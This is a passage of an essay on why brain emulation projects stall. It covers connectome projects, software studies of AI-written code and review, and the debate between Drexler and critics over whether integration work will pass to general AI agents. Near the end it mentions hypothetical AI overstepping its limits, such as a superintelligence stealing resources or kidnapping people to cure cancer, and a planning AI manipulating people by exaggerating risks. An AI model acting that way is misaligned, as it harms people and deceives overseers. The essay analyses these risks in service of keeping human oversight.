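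That was a failure in the directive layer of integration. The participants disagreed about which kinds of neuroscience belonged in the project, and faster tools, file formats or fault-finding software couldn't have settled that. The disagreement probably delayed the project less than the missing data did, since even a well-governed project would have had no mammalian connectome to work from in 2015. Schons gives a milder assessment, saying that the work produced useful tools and data but that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

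### MICrONS and FlyWire

MICrONS is the closest project so far to the mouse circuit in the earlier example, because it recorded activity in and mapped the same piece of one animal's brain. A team at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas recorded the mouse's brain activity, the Allen Institute sliced and imaged the tissue, and a group at Princeton University led the tracing. The programme started in 2016, and the teams practised on a block of cortex about 250 by 140 by 90 micrometres before attempting a cubic millimetre. The consortium put a first version of the larger dataset online in 2021 and published its main papers in 2025.

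The recording took 14 sessions of 80 minutes, spread over six days. Almost all of the nine years went to developing the methods, imaging, tracing, matching cells and correcting errors. Proofreading was still far from finished when the papers came out. By January 2025, people had corrected just over 1,700 axons in a volume that contains about 120,000 neurons. At 40 hours per axon, those corrections would have taken 34 person-years, about as much as the entire fly brain needed. The real figure may be lower, since 40 hours is typical only of the more complex cells.

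FlyWire's progress also depended on proofreading. In 2018, another group published electron microscope images of a whole female fly brain and traced 120 neurons as a demonstration, which took 11.2 hours per neuron. At that rate, tracing all of the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons would have taken about 780 person-years. A separate project then used automatic segmentation to reconstruct 22,000 neurons in part of another fly's brain, with 50–100 person-years of proofreading, or about 4.5 to 9 hours per neuron. FlyWire mapped the whole brain imaged in 2018 in 33 person-years and published the result in October 2024.

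Better segmentation accounts for much of the improvement, but the way FlyWire organised the work also helped. Its consortium had members at 127 institutions. Paid proofreaders did much of the routine correction, scientists worked on the circuits they studied, and volunteers helped. They all edited the same online copy of the brain. Software called CAVE, which MICrONS also uses, keeps a history of every edit, so an analyst can retrieve the connectome as it was on a given date. This prevents the mix-ups between releases described earlier.

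In both projects, the visible delay was labour within one stage, the kind of delay that narrow tools can remove. Neither project suggests that people were very slow at combining the work of different groups. But the published dates don't separate proofreading from the time people spent tracing faults between stages, so the delay could include a good deal of integration work.

### A virtual fly from public parts

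By the end of 2024, the parts for a virtual fly with a brain and a body were all public. Philip Shiu and colleagues had turned the FlyWire connectome into a simple model of the whole brain. Lappalainen and colleagues had published their model of the visual system. Pavan Ramdya's group at EPFL, a Swiss university, had released the second version of NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. The body alone took years of work. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* traces the group's software back to a 2019 program for tracking a fly's legs on camera.

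In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, posted a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The company presented it as a whole-brain emulation, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

The technical account that followed, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and described the work as an integration of existing models. Five people did the work, including Shiu. The program runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the corresponding sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body,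 and uses that activity to switch on walking, turning, grooming or feeding. The body moves, and its new position determines what the fly senses in the next step.

Running the two models side by side was easier than deciding how strongly a given taste should activate a sensory neuron, or how far the simulated fly should turn when a descending neuron fires at a given rate. Nobody had measured these relationships well enough, so the team chose the values by hand. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon used only a handful. The visual model was connected to the rest but had little effect on the simulated fly's behaviour.

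Independent critics argued that the video couldn't show whether the brain model worked. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that NeuroMechFly's own controllers can already produce walking and grooming, so the connectome only has to select one. A short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) adds that such a body can turn a badly timed or even random signal into a normal-looking step, and so hide the brain model's errors. It also notes that the glowing neurons in the video came from the visual model, while Shiu's model selected the behaviour.

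Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the same point with an experiment. Her team made a fly's body walk by connecting it to the worm's connectome and training a separate network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests that researchers check, as a control, whether a randomly wired brain produces the same behaviour. Shiu partly agreed with the critics, telling The Transmitter that Eon's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

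Researchers can evidently combine parts made by separate groups quickly once the parts are public. Shiu's brain model appeared in the same issue of *Nature* as the FlyWire connectome it used, because the consortium had shared its data before publication. The second version of NeuroMechFly already included the Lappalainen visual model. Eon's video came about 15 months after the last of its parts, and the company had shown a poster of the work the previous year. Brunton's team began in December 2025 and posted a preprint less than four months later, about two weeks after Eon's announcement.

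These cases were favourable because every part was software, the teams were small, and Eon had the person who built the brain model. Their work was also mostly technical integration. Eon got the files and time steps to work together, but it had no test that a wrong brain model would clearly fail, so it had little reason to trace faults back to the connectome or the synapses. Diagnosing such faults would begin with a test like Cowley's control, or with a comparison between the model's internal activity and recordings from real flies, and could take much longer than four months.

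Some of the data that Eon lacked has since been published. Andregg said in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that his team couldn't trace the motor neurons because FlyWire had not scanned the body. In June 2026 *Nature* published a connectome of the fly's entire nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that it also traces how the central nervous system interacts with the rest of the body.

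Then, on 3 September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a male fly's complete connectome, covering the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google produced it with the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and other partners, and calls it the largest brain map to date. The map contains about 166,000 neurons. The data had been available since late 2025, so modellers could use it most of a year before the paper appeared.

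A team could now try to replace some of Eon's hand-chosen links with real wiring from a connectome. It would still have to estimate the strength of those links, because a connectome doesn't record how fast a leg moves when a neuron fires.

### Is measurement the real limit?

Zanichelli and colleagues think missing data is the main limit on models. They argue that researchers need to activate or silence particular neurons and see what changes, because many sets of parameters can fit the same connectome and recordings. Researchers also need the wiring, the recordings and preferably the chemistry from the same animal, because individuals differ and an average of several brains may not work like any of them.

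Datasets that combine wiring, activity and chemistry from the same animal are extremely rare. MICrONS has wiring and activity from one mouse but little chemistry. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons in the worm C. elegans and 70–80% of those in a larval zebrafish, but they are usually too slow to capture individual spikes. One interpretation is that integration has rarely been the bottleneck because there has been so little data to integrate.

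Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the animals' brain activity. The predictions held up for about 20 time steps of roughly 0.7 seconds each. Based on how quickly the error fell as they added data, they estimated that accurate predictions over 180 steps would take about 30 times as much, or recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Better coordination between modellers wouldn't produce those recordings. The estimate assumes that the trend continues, and it concerns only predicting activity, which a model could do without working like a worm.

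The fly offers the best support for the missing-data explanation, because researchers modelled its brain both before and after they had a full connectome. Models published in 2019 and 2022 covered about 15% of the neurons, guessed which cells were connected from how close together they lay, and were poor at predicting what specific neurons would do. Shiu's model, which used FlyWire's measured connections and had only one free parameter, got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Shiu's team also had better estimates of which transmitter each neuron uses, and it tested mainly feeding and grooming, which fly researchers understand unusually well. But the improvement came as soon as the connectome data did, which fits the missing-data explanation.

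But an aligned dataset is itself a product of integration. MICrONS has one because its recording, imaging and tracing teams agreed to work on the same mouse and then matched its cells. Such datasets may be rare partly because few groups have managed to work together in this way. For the worm, the necessary microscopes and sensors have existed for about ten years, and the Asterisk essay says that researchers now need to use them on thousands of animals. They lack, among other things, someone with the money and authority to organise that work.

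Coordination matters less in larger animals, because the limit is physical and no management structure can remove it. With current methods, light penetrates less than a millimetre into brain tissue, and the air-filled tubes in a fly's brain scatter it. The delays in these projects therefore have more than one kind of cause, some of which neither explanation covers.

| Delay | Explanation that fits | Reason |
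|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 to about 2015 | Missing data | Researchers could measure only a few neurons at a time |
| Worm, about 2015 to now | Both | The instruments exist, but no one has organised recordings on the scale required |
| OpenWorm's one-way link from brain to body | Mainly integration | BAAIWorm closed the loop partly with OpenWorm's components |
| Blue Brain's statistical wiring | Missing data | No mammalian connectome existed |
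| Human Brain Project's dispute | Integration | The participants disagreed about what the project should study |
| MICrONS and FlyWire, from images to papers | Mostly neither | Proofreading took years of labour |
| Eon's hand-chosen links between brain and body | Missing data | No one had measured how the neurons control movement |

A zebrafish may soon provide a better test. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it responded to different visual scenes, and they released the data as a public benchmark called ZAPBench. They are also mapping the same fish's connectome. If adding the connectome quickly improves predictions on the benchmark, that will strengthen the missing-data explanation. If groups instead spend years struggling to match cells and find errors before they can use the data, that will suggest integration is a larger part of the problem.

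### Remedies that don't need general agents

Shared formats are the easiest remedy. Neurodata Without Borders, a standard for recordings of neural activity, gives laboratories a common way to store the signals and the details of the experiment. When data isn't uniform, modellers have to standardise it themselves. Simeon and colleagues took recordings of worms that were crawling, immobilised, asleep or under stimulation, put the signals on a common scale and resampled them to matching time steps so that they could train on all the data together.

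But formats tend to cover one kind of data at a time, and a brain emulation programme would most need a standard for connecting different kinds of data from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues found no standard procedure for connecting activity, wiring and behaviour from the same zebrafish, even though it is one of the easiest animals to study in all three ways.

Common infrastructure goes further by letting people share the data and the tools for changing it. CAVE did this for proofreading. ZAPBench does something similar for modelling, since every group predicts the same held-out activity and can compare its score with the others. A shared test like this shows when a model has failed, but someone still has to find out why.

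A focused research organisation can put all the specialists under one management. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the failures in worm modelling directly contributed to the idea, yet nobody has set up such an organisation for the worm. E11 Bio is one of the first focused research organisations. In its pilot study, the protein barcodes described earlier made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single colour did. That suggests such an organisation can build a good mapping tool, but E11 Bio hasn't tried the harder task of joining mapping to recording and modelling.

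Steady funding may matter as much as the type of organisation. In 2023 a group led by Harvard, with Google, the Allen Institute and several universities, received a $33 million grant to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Changing priorities at the US National Institutes of Health appear to have disrupted the grant in 2025, though the technical work seems to be continuing without it. If the project finishes late, anyone looking only at its dates could mistake a funding problem for an integration problem.

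### No project ran twice

Nobody has rerun OpenWorm to find out how much integration delayed it or how much the missing data mattered. Testing the first would have meant using the same data with all the specialists in one institute, and testing the second would have meant keeping the loose network but giving it today's recordings. Comparisons between different projects are a poor substitute. Blue Brain and FlyWire differed in animal, budget, decade and goal, so FlyWire's success and Blue Brain's disappointment can't be attributed to any single cause.

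The participants' explanations are useful but not neutral. Larson wanted an institute for worm research, and the Asterisk essay is by someone building a worm simulation from new kinds of recordings. Shiu co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which stresses the shortage of data, and works at Eon, which plans to scan a fly's brain and body. They may all be right, since people often work on a problem because they think it is the important one. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders would be.

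Integration work can also go unnoticed in slow projects because it overlaps with other stages, as in the earlier example of imaging. Even several years of matching cells and tracing faults might not have delayed the MICrONS papers, because proofreading was going on at the same time.

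## What studies of research and software teams show

One unusual leader or budget distorts a study of many teams less than it distorts a comparison of a few famous projects. The best-known of these studies on scientific collaboration are about two decades old. Recent studies of programmers are more relevant because they examine what happens to human reviewers when AI speeds up the step before review.

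### Universities, disciplines and experts

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied 62 collaborations that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999. According to their abstract, reprinted in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects whose leaders came from more disciplines had as many positive outcomes as projects with fewer. Projects spread over more universities were significantly less well coordinated and had fewer reported positive outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced these problems only slightly.

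Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, then examined 491 projects funded by the same agency. They counted outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects did better when they clearly divided responsibility for tasks and when investigators shared knowledge with one another. Projects with more universities presumably needed more of this coordination but did less of it, and the shortfall statistically accounted for their poorer results.

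Both studies relied on researchers' accounts of their own projects. Nobody assigned universities to projects at random, so a project with six universities may also have had a harder goal or less money for each group. Information technology has also improved since then, and Mors et al. point out that this makes it easier for dispersed teams to coordinate, although time zones, misunderstandings and conflicting incentives can still delay them.

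The results suggest that putting chemists, microscopists and modellers on one brain emulation project need not harm it in itself, but spreading them over many institutions probably would. This fits Stephen Larson's wish for a single institute for worm research. The results don't give a value for the integration share, because they count outcomes and not how long anyone waited.

One institute would still need people who understand several stages, and such people may be getting harder to find. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn to reach the frontier, and that people respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in teams. Jones tested the idea on American inventors and found that over time they had become older at their first patent,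 changed fields less often and worked in larger teams. In *Why and Wherefore of Increased Scientific Collaboration*, Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff describe a similar trend in science, with a steady rise in the number of authors per paper.

If Jones is right, a programme can't easily avoid hand-offs by hiring people who can do everything. AI tools might lighten the burden of knowledge by explaining an unfamiliar stage to a specialist from another, but they might also add to it, since someone has to learn how each new tool fails.

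In 2015 a committee of the US National Academies listed seven features that make team science difficult: diverse members, a need to integrate deep knowledge, large size, goals that conflict with those of other teams, changing membership, members spread across different places, and tasks that depend heavily on each other. A mouse emulation programme would have most of them. Its members could avoid being spread out by working at one site, but their tasks would still depend on each other.

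### The same recording in ten laboratories

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States that began in 2017, tested how far agreed procedures can make data from separate laboratories comparable. Its members first built the same apparatus and trained mice on the same task, in which a mouse turns a wheel to show which side of a screen a pattern has appeared on. The results, published in 2021, covered 140 mice trained in seven laboratories. The mice learned at different speeds in different laboratories, but the group found no significant differences in behaviour between laboratories once the mice were fully trained.

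Recording from neurons proved harder to standardise. Ten laboratories repeated one experiment a total of 121 times, inserting the same type of electrode probe at the same target in the brains of mice doing the task. Some results still varied greatly, partly because the probes didn't always end up where the experimenters had aimed them. Some common statistical tests on single neurons were also too weak to give consistent answers. Results agreed better after the group excluded recordings that failed its quality checks, which used both the electrical signals and images of the tissue.

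A standard file format would not have revealed a misplaced probe. To find one, someone has to compare the recording with brain images taken after the experiment. The team in the mouse circuit example similarly has to compare its model's errors with records from other stages.

Agreement also took time. The collaboration published its behavioural results four years after it began, and a map of activity across the whole mouse brain, based on recordings from 12 laboratories, in 2025. The members spent much of those eight years building equipment, training mice and recording, so eight years is an upper limit on the time they needed to agree. A programme that must also match wiring and chemistry to activity would have more to standardise.

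### A company that doubled its code

Programmers who use AI are a closer parallel to scientists working with faster narrow tools. Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before it is merged into the shared program. AI can write the changes much faster, but someone still has to decide whether to merge them.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and allows for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months.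 These estimates cover the 564 developers who had been active in at least three months.

Those developers each submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues' main estimate, based on changes within each developer, is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods may underestimate the effect, since they treat the company's steep rise in early 2026 as a general change over time and not as a result of AI.

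Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table combines these percentages with the growth in volume, so its figures are approximate.

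| Human review | For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | For the 310 that replaced them by April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

Commented reviews grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, so each reviewer did roughly as much of this work as before. If the company had required comments on 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had written the same number of comments, total output could have grown only about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. Human review had become the limit, and the company avoided it by accepting more code without comment or without any human review.

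Waiting times followed a similar course. Before the surge, 90% of the merged pull requests that received a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. This 90th-percentile time peaked at 114 hours, as one would expect from a queue near capacity, and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, mainly because a smaller share received a commented review.

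None of this caused an obvious fall in quality. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than other kinds of work, to 2.6 times their earlier level at the AI use reached by April 2026. But after adjusting for the general increase in activity, developers who submitted an AI-written change were no more likely to return within two weeks with a fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI code. They also had no data on service failures or on how hard the code will be to maintain. The steepest growth came only months before the records end, so slow-developing problems would have had little time to appear.

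The company's reviewers had twice as much to review each month because the company was producing more. A team with a fixed goal, such as one working mouse model, needs roughly the same number of checks however fast its tools are, although the checks arrive sooner. The earlier formula should therefore use the work per change. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size. If the extra time reflected extra work, the growth multiplier, *g*, would be about 1.2. This is only weak evidence, because a pull request can spend most of those hours waiting. But a multiplier of 1.2 would leave most of the time savings intact, even for the programme in which integration takes four-tenths of the time.

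### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work further, from the first lines of code to a finished release. They used data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Non-users from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison because some were probably using AI privately.

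The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents edit files while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents work on their own and submit a finished pull request. The table shows output 21–30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

| Stage | Autocomplete alone | All three generations |
|---|---|---|
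| Lines of code | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

In total, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. These totals add effects from separate groups of developers, some from 2022 and others from 2025, so no single group went through the whole change. The figure for releases is the least certain because most developers had published none in the weeks before adoption and were excluded from that calculation. Among interactive agents, Claude Code raised releases by 29%, but the estimates for two other tools were close to zero.

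People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to a paid GitHub plan showed no lasting rise in commits. Commits rose by about 23% among users of Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers, but Docker itself may have caused some of that rise. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%, so busy periods can explain only a small part of the effect.

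Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with fresh effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and people put the same effort into the next stage as before, that stage's output grows by a factor of:

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the weight of the incoming material. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how well more of that material can make up for a shortage of human effort. When *σ* is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and if *θ* is 0.75, unlimited incoming material can raise the next stage's output at most fourfold.

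The model fits the autocomplete results best when *θ* is about 0.75 and *σ* is about 0.25. With those values, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59%. The model is simple, with two parameters fitted to five results, and Demirer and colleagues don't claim that it describes the real production process. The ceiling is low partly because people's effort at the later stages stays fixed. A brain emulation programme could raise the ceiling by moving people from proofreading to integration, if they had the skills. The tools can also help with later stages. Agents raised pull requests by more than the model predicted from the extra code alone, probably because they help to prepare pull requests as well as write code.

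The two software studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Both measured submitted pull requests, where one found 2.09 times as many in the raw data and the other estimated 2.5 times. The figure of 1.3 is for releases, and He and colleagues had no release records, so nobody knows whether the company shipped twice as much software. The company's number of merged pull requests kept rising partly because it stopped requiring human review for many of them.

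Releases are an imperfect measure too. A team that releases a new version every month can put twice as much into each one without increasing the count. But app store data also suggest that some of the extra code isn't reaching users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But ratings in the apps' first three months, a rough measure of use, stayed about level between 2024 and 2025. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time to find them. Brain researchers could have a similar problem if AI gave them hundreds of candidate models and they had only enough recordings to test a few.

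### Slower tests and hidden errors

Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software, the field where AI is most advanced. Their findings are most relevant to the technical layer of integration, because much of it is software. Programmers can test a file converter within minutes and undo a bad change to it. CAVE, the system that MICrONS and FlyWire used, similarly keeps a history of edits to connectomes. The fast checks that catch errors in ordinary code should therefore catch many errors in a brain emulation pipeline.

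They would catch fewer errors in the science. A false merge can produce a valid file, and the first sign of trouble may be a model that fails months later. If a team refits its model every week and finds the merge after six months, about 26 versions of the model will contain the error, and the team will have to recheck any decisions based on them. A search for fixes within two weeks, like the one at the software company, would have missed the error.

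Brain researchers also have fewer independent answers to check their work against. A programmer can often specify what a function should return, but nobody has a correct copy of a particular mouse's wiring. Software can still flag some errors without one, such as a traced neuron with two cell bodies, which must contain a merge. The simulated circuits with planted errors described earlier can also test a pipeline. Neither method would reveal a receptor that the team never stained for.

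Automated review might still help with scientific judgement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged that 81.8% of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only about half of the panel's specific criticisms. Adding an AI reviewer to a brain emulation team therefore looks useful, but replacing all the human reviewers with similar AI systems could leave the same faults undetected each time.

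Slow experiments also give reviewers time that programmers lack, since people can check early data while imaging continues. As imaging gets faster, a programme in a hurry might, like the software company, let more work through without human review. If it measured progress by the number of neurons traced each month, the figures would improve immediately, but the errors might not show up until a model failed.

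## The argument that integration will pass to general agents

When people can't keep up with a programme's tools, the programme can skip some checks, as the software company did, or give the work to AI. Writers on AI safety have disagreed for years about what kind of AI could do such work. Some think a large collection of specialised systems could do it. Others think general agents will take over because they are faster and don't have to wait for people. Little of this debate is about brain emulation, but the two sides disagree about work like integration.

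### Drexler's alternative to an all-purpose agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI could come to do anything people can do, even if no one builds an all-purpose agent. Developers would build many separate services, including services that develop new ones. Drexler calls this collection comprehensive AI services and counts it as general artificial intelligence once it can supply a service for any task, whether or not any single system in it pursues an open-ended goal.

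His model is the division of labour in a large company. Chemists, accountants and engineers can train at the same time because each needs little of what the others know. He argues that the people who coordinate a chemical plant need only a small part of the specialists' knowledge. He sees the same pattern inside AI systems. In a translation system from 2017, one component sent each piece of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, which had specialised during training.

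Such a collection needs a way to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggests describing every task and every service by a long list of numbers, and training the system so that a task's list resembles the lists of services that do it well. AI systems often measure the resemblance between two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of their overall size. The answer is 1 if the lists have the same proportions, and usually close to 0 if they are long and point in random directions. One algorithm he cites can find the 100 closest matches among more than ten million lists within milliseconds. If nothing is close enough, the system passes the task to a slower and more expensive service that builds new ones.

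Matching of this kind could handle much of the technical layer of integration. It would send each batch of images to the segmentation service that suits its staining method, and incompatible files to a converter. It would help less with diagnosis, because nobody can choose the right service to fix a failed mouse model until someone knows whether the cause is a false merge or a missing receptor. The missing receptor is also a counterexample to the claim that coordinators need little specialist knowledge, since finding it took knowledge of both staining and mouse physiology.

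### Three roles for people

Drexler also distinguished participation, guidance and monitoring as roles for people once AI does most of the research. Participation means acting inside the research loop, where a slow person can delay everything. Guidance means setting the aims and judging the results. Monitoring means watching what the systems use and produce, so that people can intervene if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the loop, so he thinks developers can gain speed by giving up participation and still keep control.

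He makes this argument only about basic AI research, such as work on algorithms and training methods. That research loop can run entirely inside computers, and its results needn't affect anyone until a developer builds an application from them. He excludes applications, many of which he expects to need repeated rounds of development with a lot of human involvement.

Brain emulation is mostly on the applied side of this line. A team that improves segmentation software using images it already has is doing something close to basic AI research, and the argument seems to work there. But the programme's main cycle of work requires living mice, surgery and months of imaging. Results also take longer to judge, because a team may have to record from another animal to find out whether its brain model is any good, while an AI developer can often score a new algorithm on stored data in minutes. Guidance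 can therefore delay a brain emulation programme where it wouldn't delay basic AI research.

Most integration is participation in Drexler's sense, because the next round of modelling has to wait for it. Setting the programme's overall goal is guidance, and choosing the next mouse falls between the two. Drexler regards human participation as optional, so on his account much of the integration will probably pass to AI. He and his critics disagree about whether that AI has to be a general agent.

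### Decisions that people could keep

Drexler expects people to hand over fast, tactical decisions to AI, such as steering a missile or trading shares, because anyone who decides slowly will lose. Strategic decisions take effect over months or years, so their quality matters more than their speed. An AI system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also offer several excellent options, with their costs and risks, and let a person choose. Someone in a hurry could pick one by instinct. Drexler concludes that competition gives leaders little reason to give up strategic decisions, and he expects them to keep their authority unless more powerful people remove them.

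Much of the directive layer of integration is strategic by this standard. Suppose a brain emulation programme makes ten large choices a year, such as which animal to record next, and each one stops all other work for a week while people discuss it. The programme loses ten weeks, or 19% of the year. If a planning service prepared the options and people took a day over each choice, the programme would lose ten days, or about 3%. An agent that made the choices instantly would save only that 3%.

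If developers give the planning service a good score whenever the programme does well, training may favour advice that makes one option look attractive by exaggerating the risks of the others. Drexler proposes scoring each option by the result expected if people chose it. That result doesn't depend on how likely they are to choose it, so persuasion wouldn't raise the score. He admits that in a competitive market the most appealing advice may still beat the most accurate.

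Drexler comes closest to brain emulation in his example of biomedical research. Nate Soares had warned in an earlier paper that a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody needs to give the whole task to one system. Separate systems could develop techniques, run experiments, model biology, compare proposals and manage projects. People would oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients, with help from AI that predicts which plans they would object to. He writes that human oversight of these areas "is not optional", partly because laws and institutions require it.

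This plan would automate the managers as well as the technicians. In the mouse circuit example, one service might compare the model's errors with the records from every stage, while another estimated the cost of each possible test. Drexler found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as a single task for one generic system. That is easier to imagine in 2026, when the same language model can write code, summarise papers and propose experiments. Drexler revisited his report in light of such models in a July 2023 follow-up, listed in LessWrong's index of the debate, *AI Services (CAIS)*. These models make it harder to separate narrow systems from general ones, but a laboratory can still choose whether to use one as a service or as an agent.

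### The argument in five steps

The opposing argument, applied to a brain emulation programme, has five premises:

1. Better narrow tools make integration the main limit on the programme's speed.
2. People can't do the integration fast enough.
3. A general agent can do it faster, and well enough.
4. No arrangement of bounded services does nearly as well.
5. Programmes will act on the difference.

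If all five premises are true, integration will pass to general agents. But a reader can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only a 33% chance. With 90% for each, the figure is 59%.

### Does integration become the limit?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern supports this premise with Amdahl's law in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI in this sense gives people information and leaves them to act on it, as a map application does when it suggests a route. Gwern's example is a share-trading system in which a person accounts for half of the delay. As the software improves, the firm gains more by removing the person. The firm might even accept an AI that makes worse decisions if it is fast or cheap enough.

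But the same law limits what an agent could gain, because it would have to wait for the tissue too. Suppose a team needs 26 weeks to record, stain and map a mouse, and spends two weeks beforehand choosing the experiment. An instant choice would make that cycle only 8% faster. But in a cycle that runs entirely on a computer, if software refits the model in an hour and a person then takes seven hours to study the result, an instant diagnosis would make the cycle eight times as fast. The pressure to replace people should therefore be much stronger for diagnosis from existing data than for choosing experiments on new animals.

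The best reason to doubt the premise is that most past projects had too little data. A programme that can't record from enough neurons will gain little from an agent that interprets the recordings faster. AI tools have so far helped more with tracing neurons than with recording their activity.

### Can people keep up?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI researcher Richard Ngo says he thinks a company wouldn't keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out. He expects companies to combine such AIs into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal like maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other scenarios.

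Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Ngo about the pressure to remove people. Shah accepted that it exists for decisions that need a quick response, as in war or surgery, but expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions for a long time. The AI would do most of the thinking, and a person would check that its advice made sense, much as a driver follows a navigation app but watches for closed roads. Such a check need not slow a company down much. Ngo answered that the AI would then be doing the chief executive's job, and that the person would be more like a board of directors, ready to stop it. Shah replied that people do have significant control over chief executives.

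The two positions have more in common than they seem to, because in both, AI does the daily work of integration. Shah defends human guidance and monitoring but doesn't claim that people could keep participating at the same speed. His reply is therefore a better argument against giving AI unlimited authority than against the premise that people can't keep up.

Nobody knows how long the human checks would take. The blogger Peter McCluskey, whom the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), considered a cancer programme in which people check every part of the plan. He thought the checks might delay a cure by hours or by months, compared with leaving everything to one agent. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling".

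The best objection to this premise is that people can get help. A team that spends two weeks looking for a fault might need only an afternoon if software had already compared the failing cells with their neighbours, the running log and the proofreading records. The programme could also hire more people, and as the earlier queue example showed, a little spare capacity can remove most of the waiting. The premise seems plausible for people using today's methods, but much less so for people with good diagnostic services. The objection fails if those services turn out to be as hard to build as general agents.

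### Would an agent do the work well enough?

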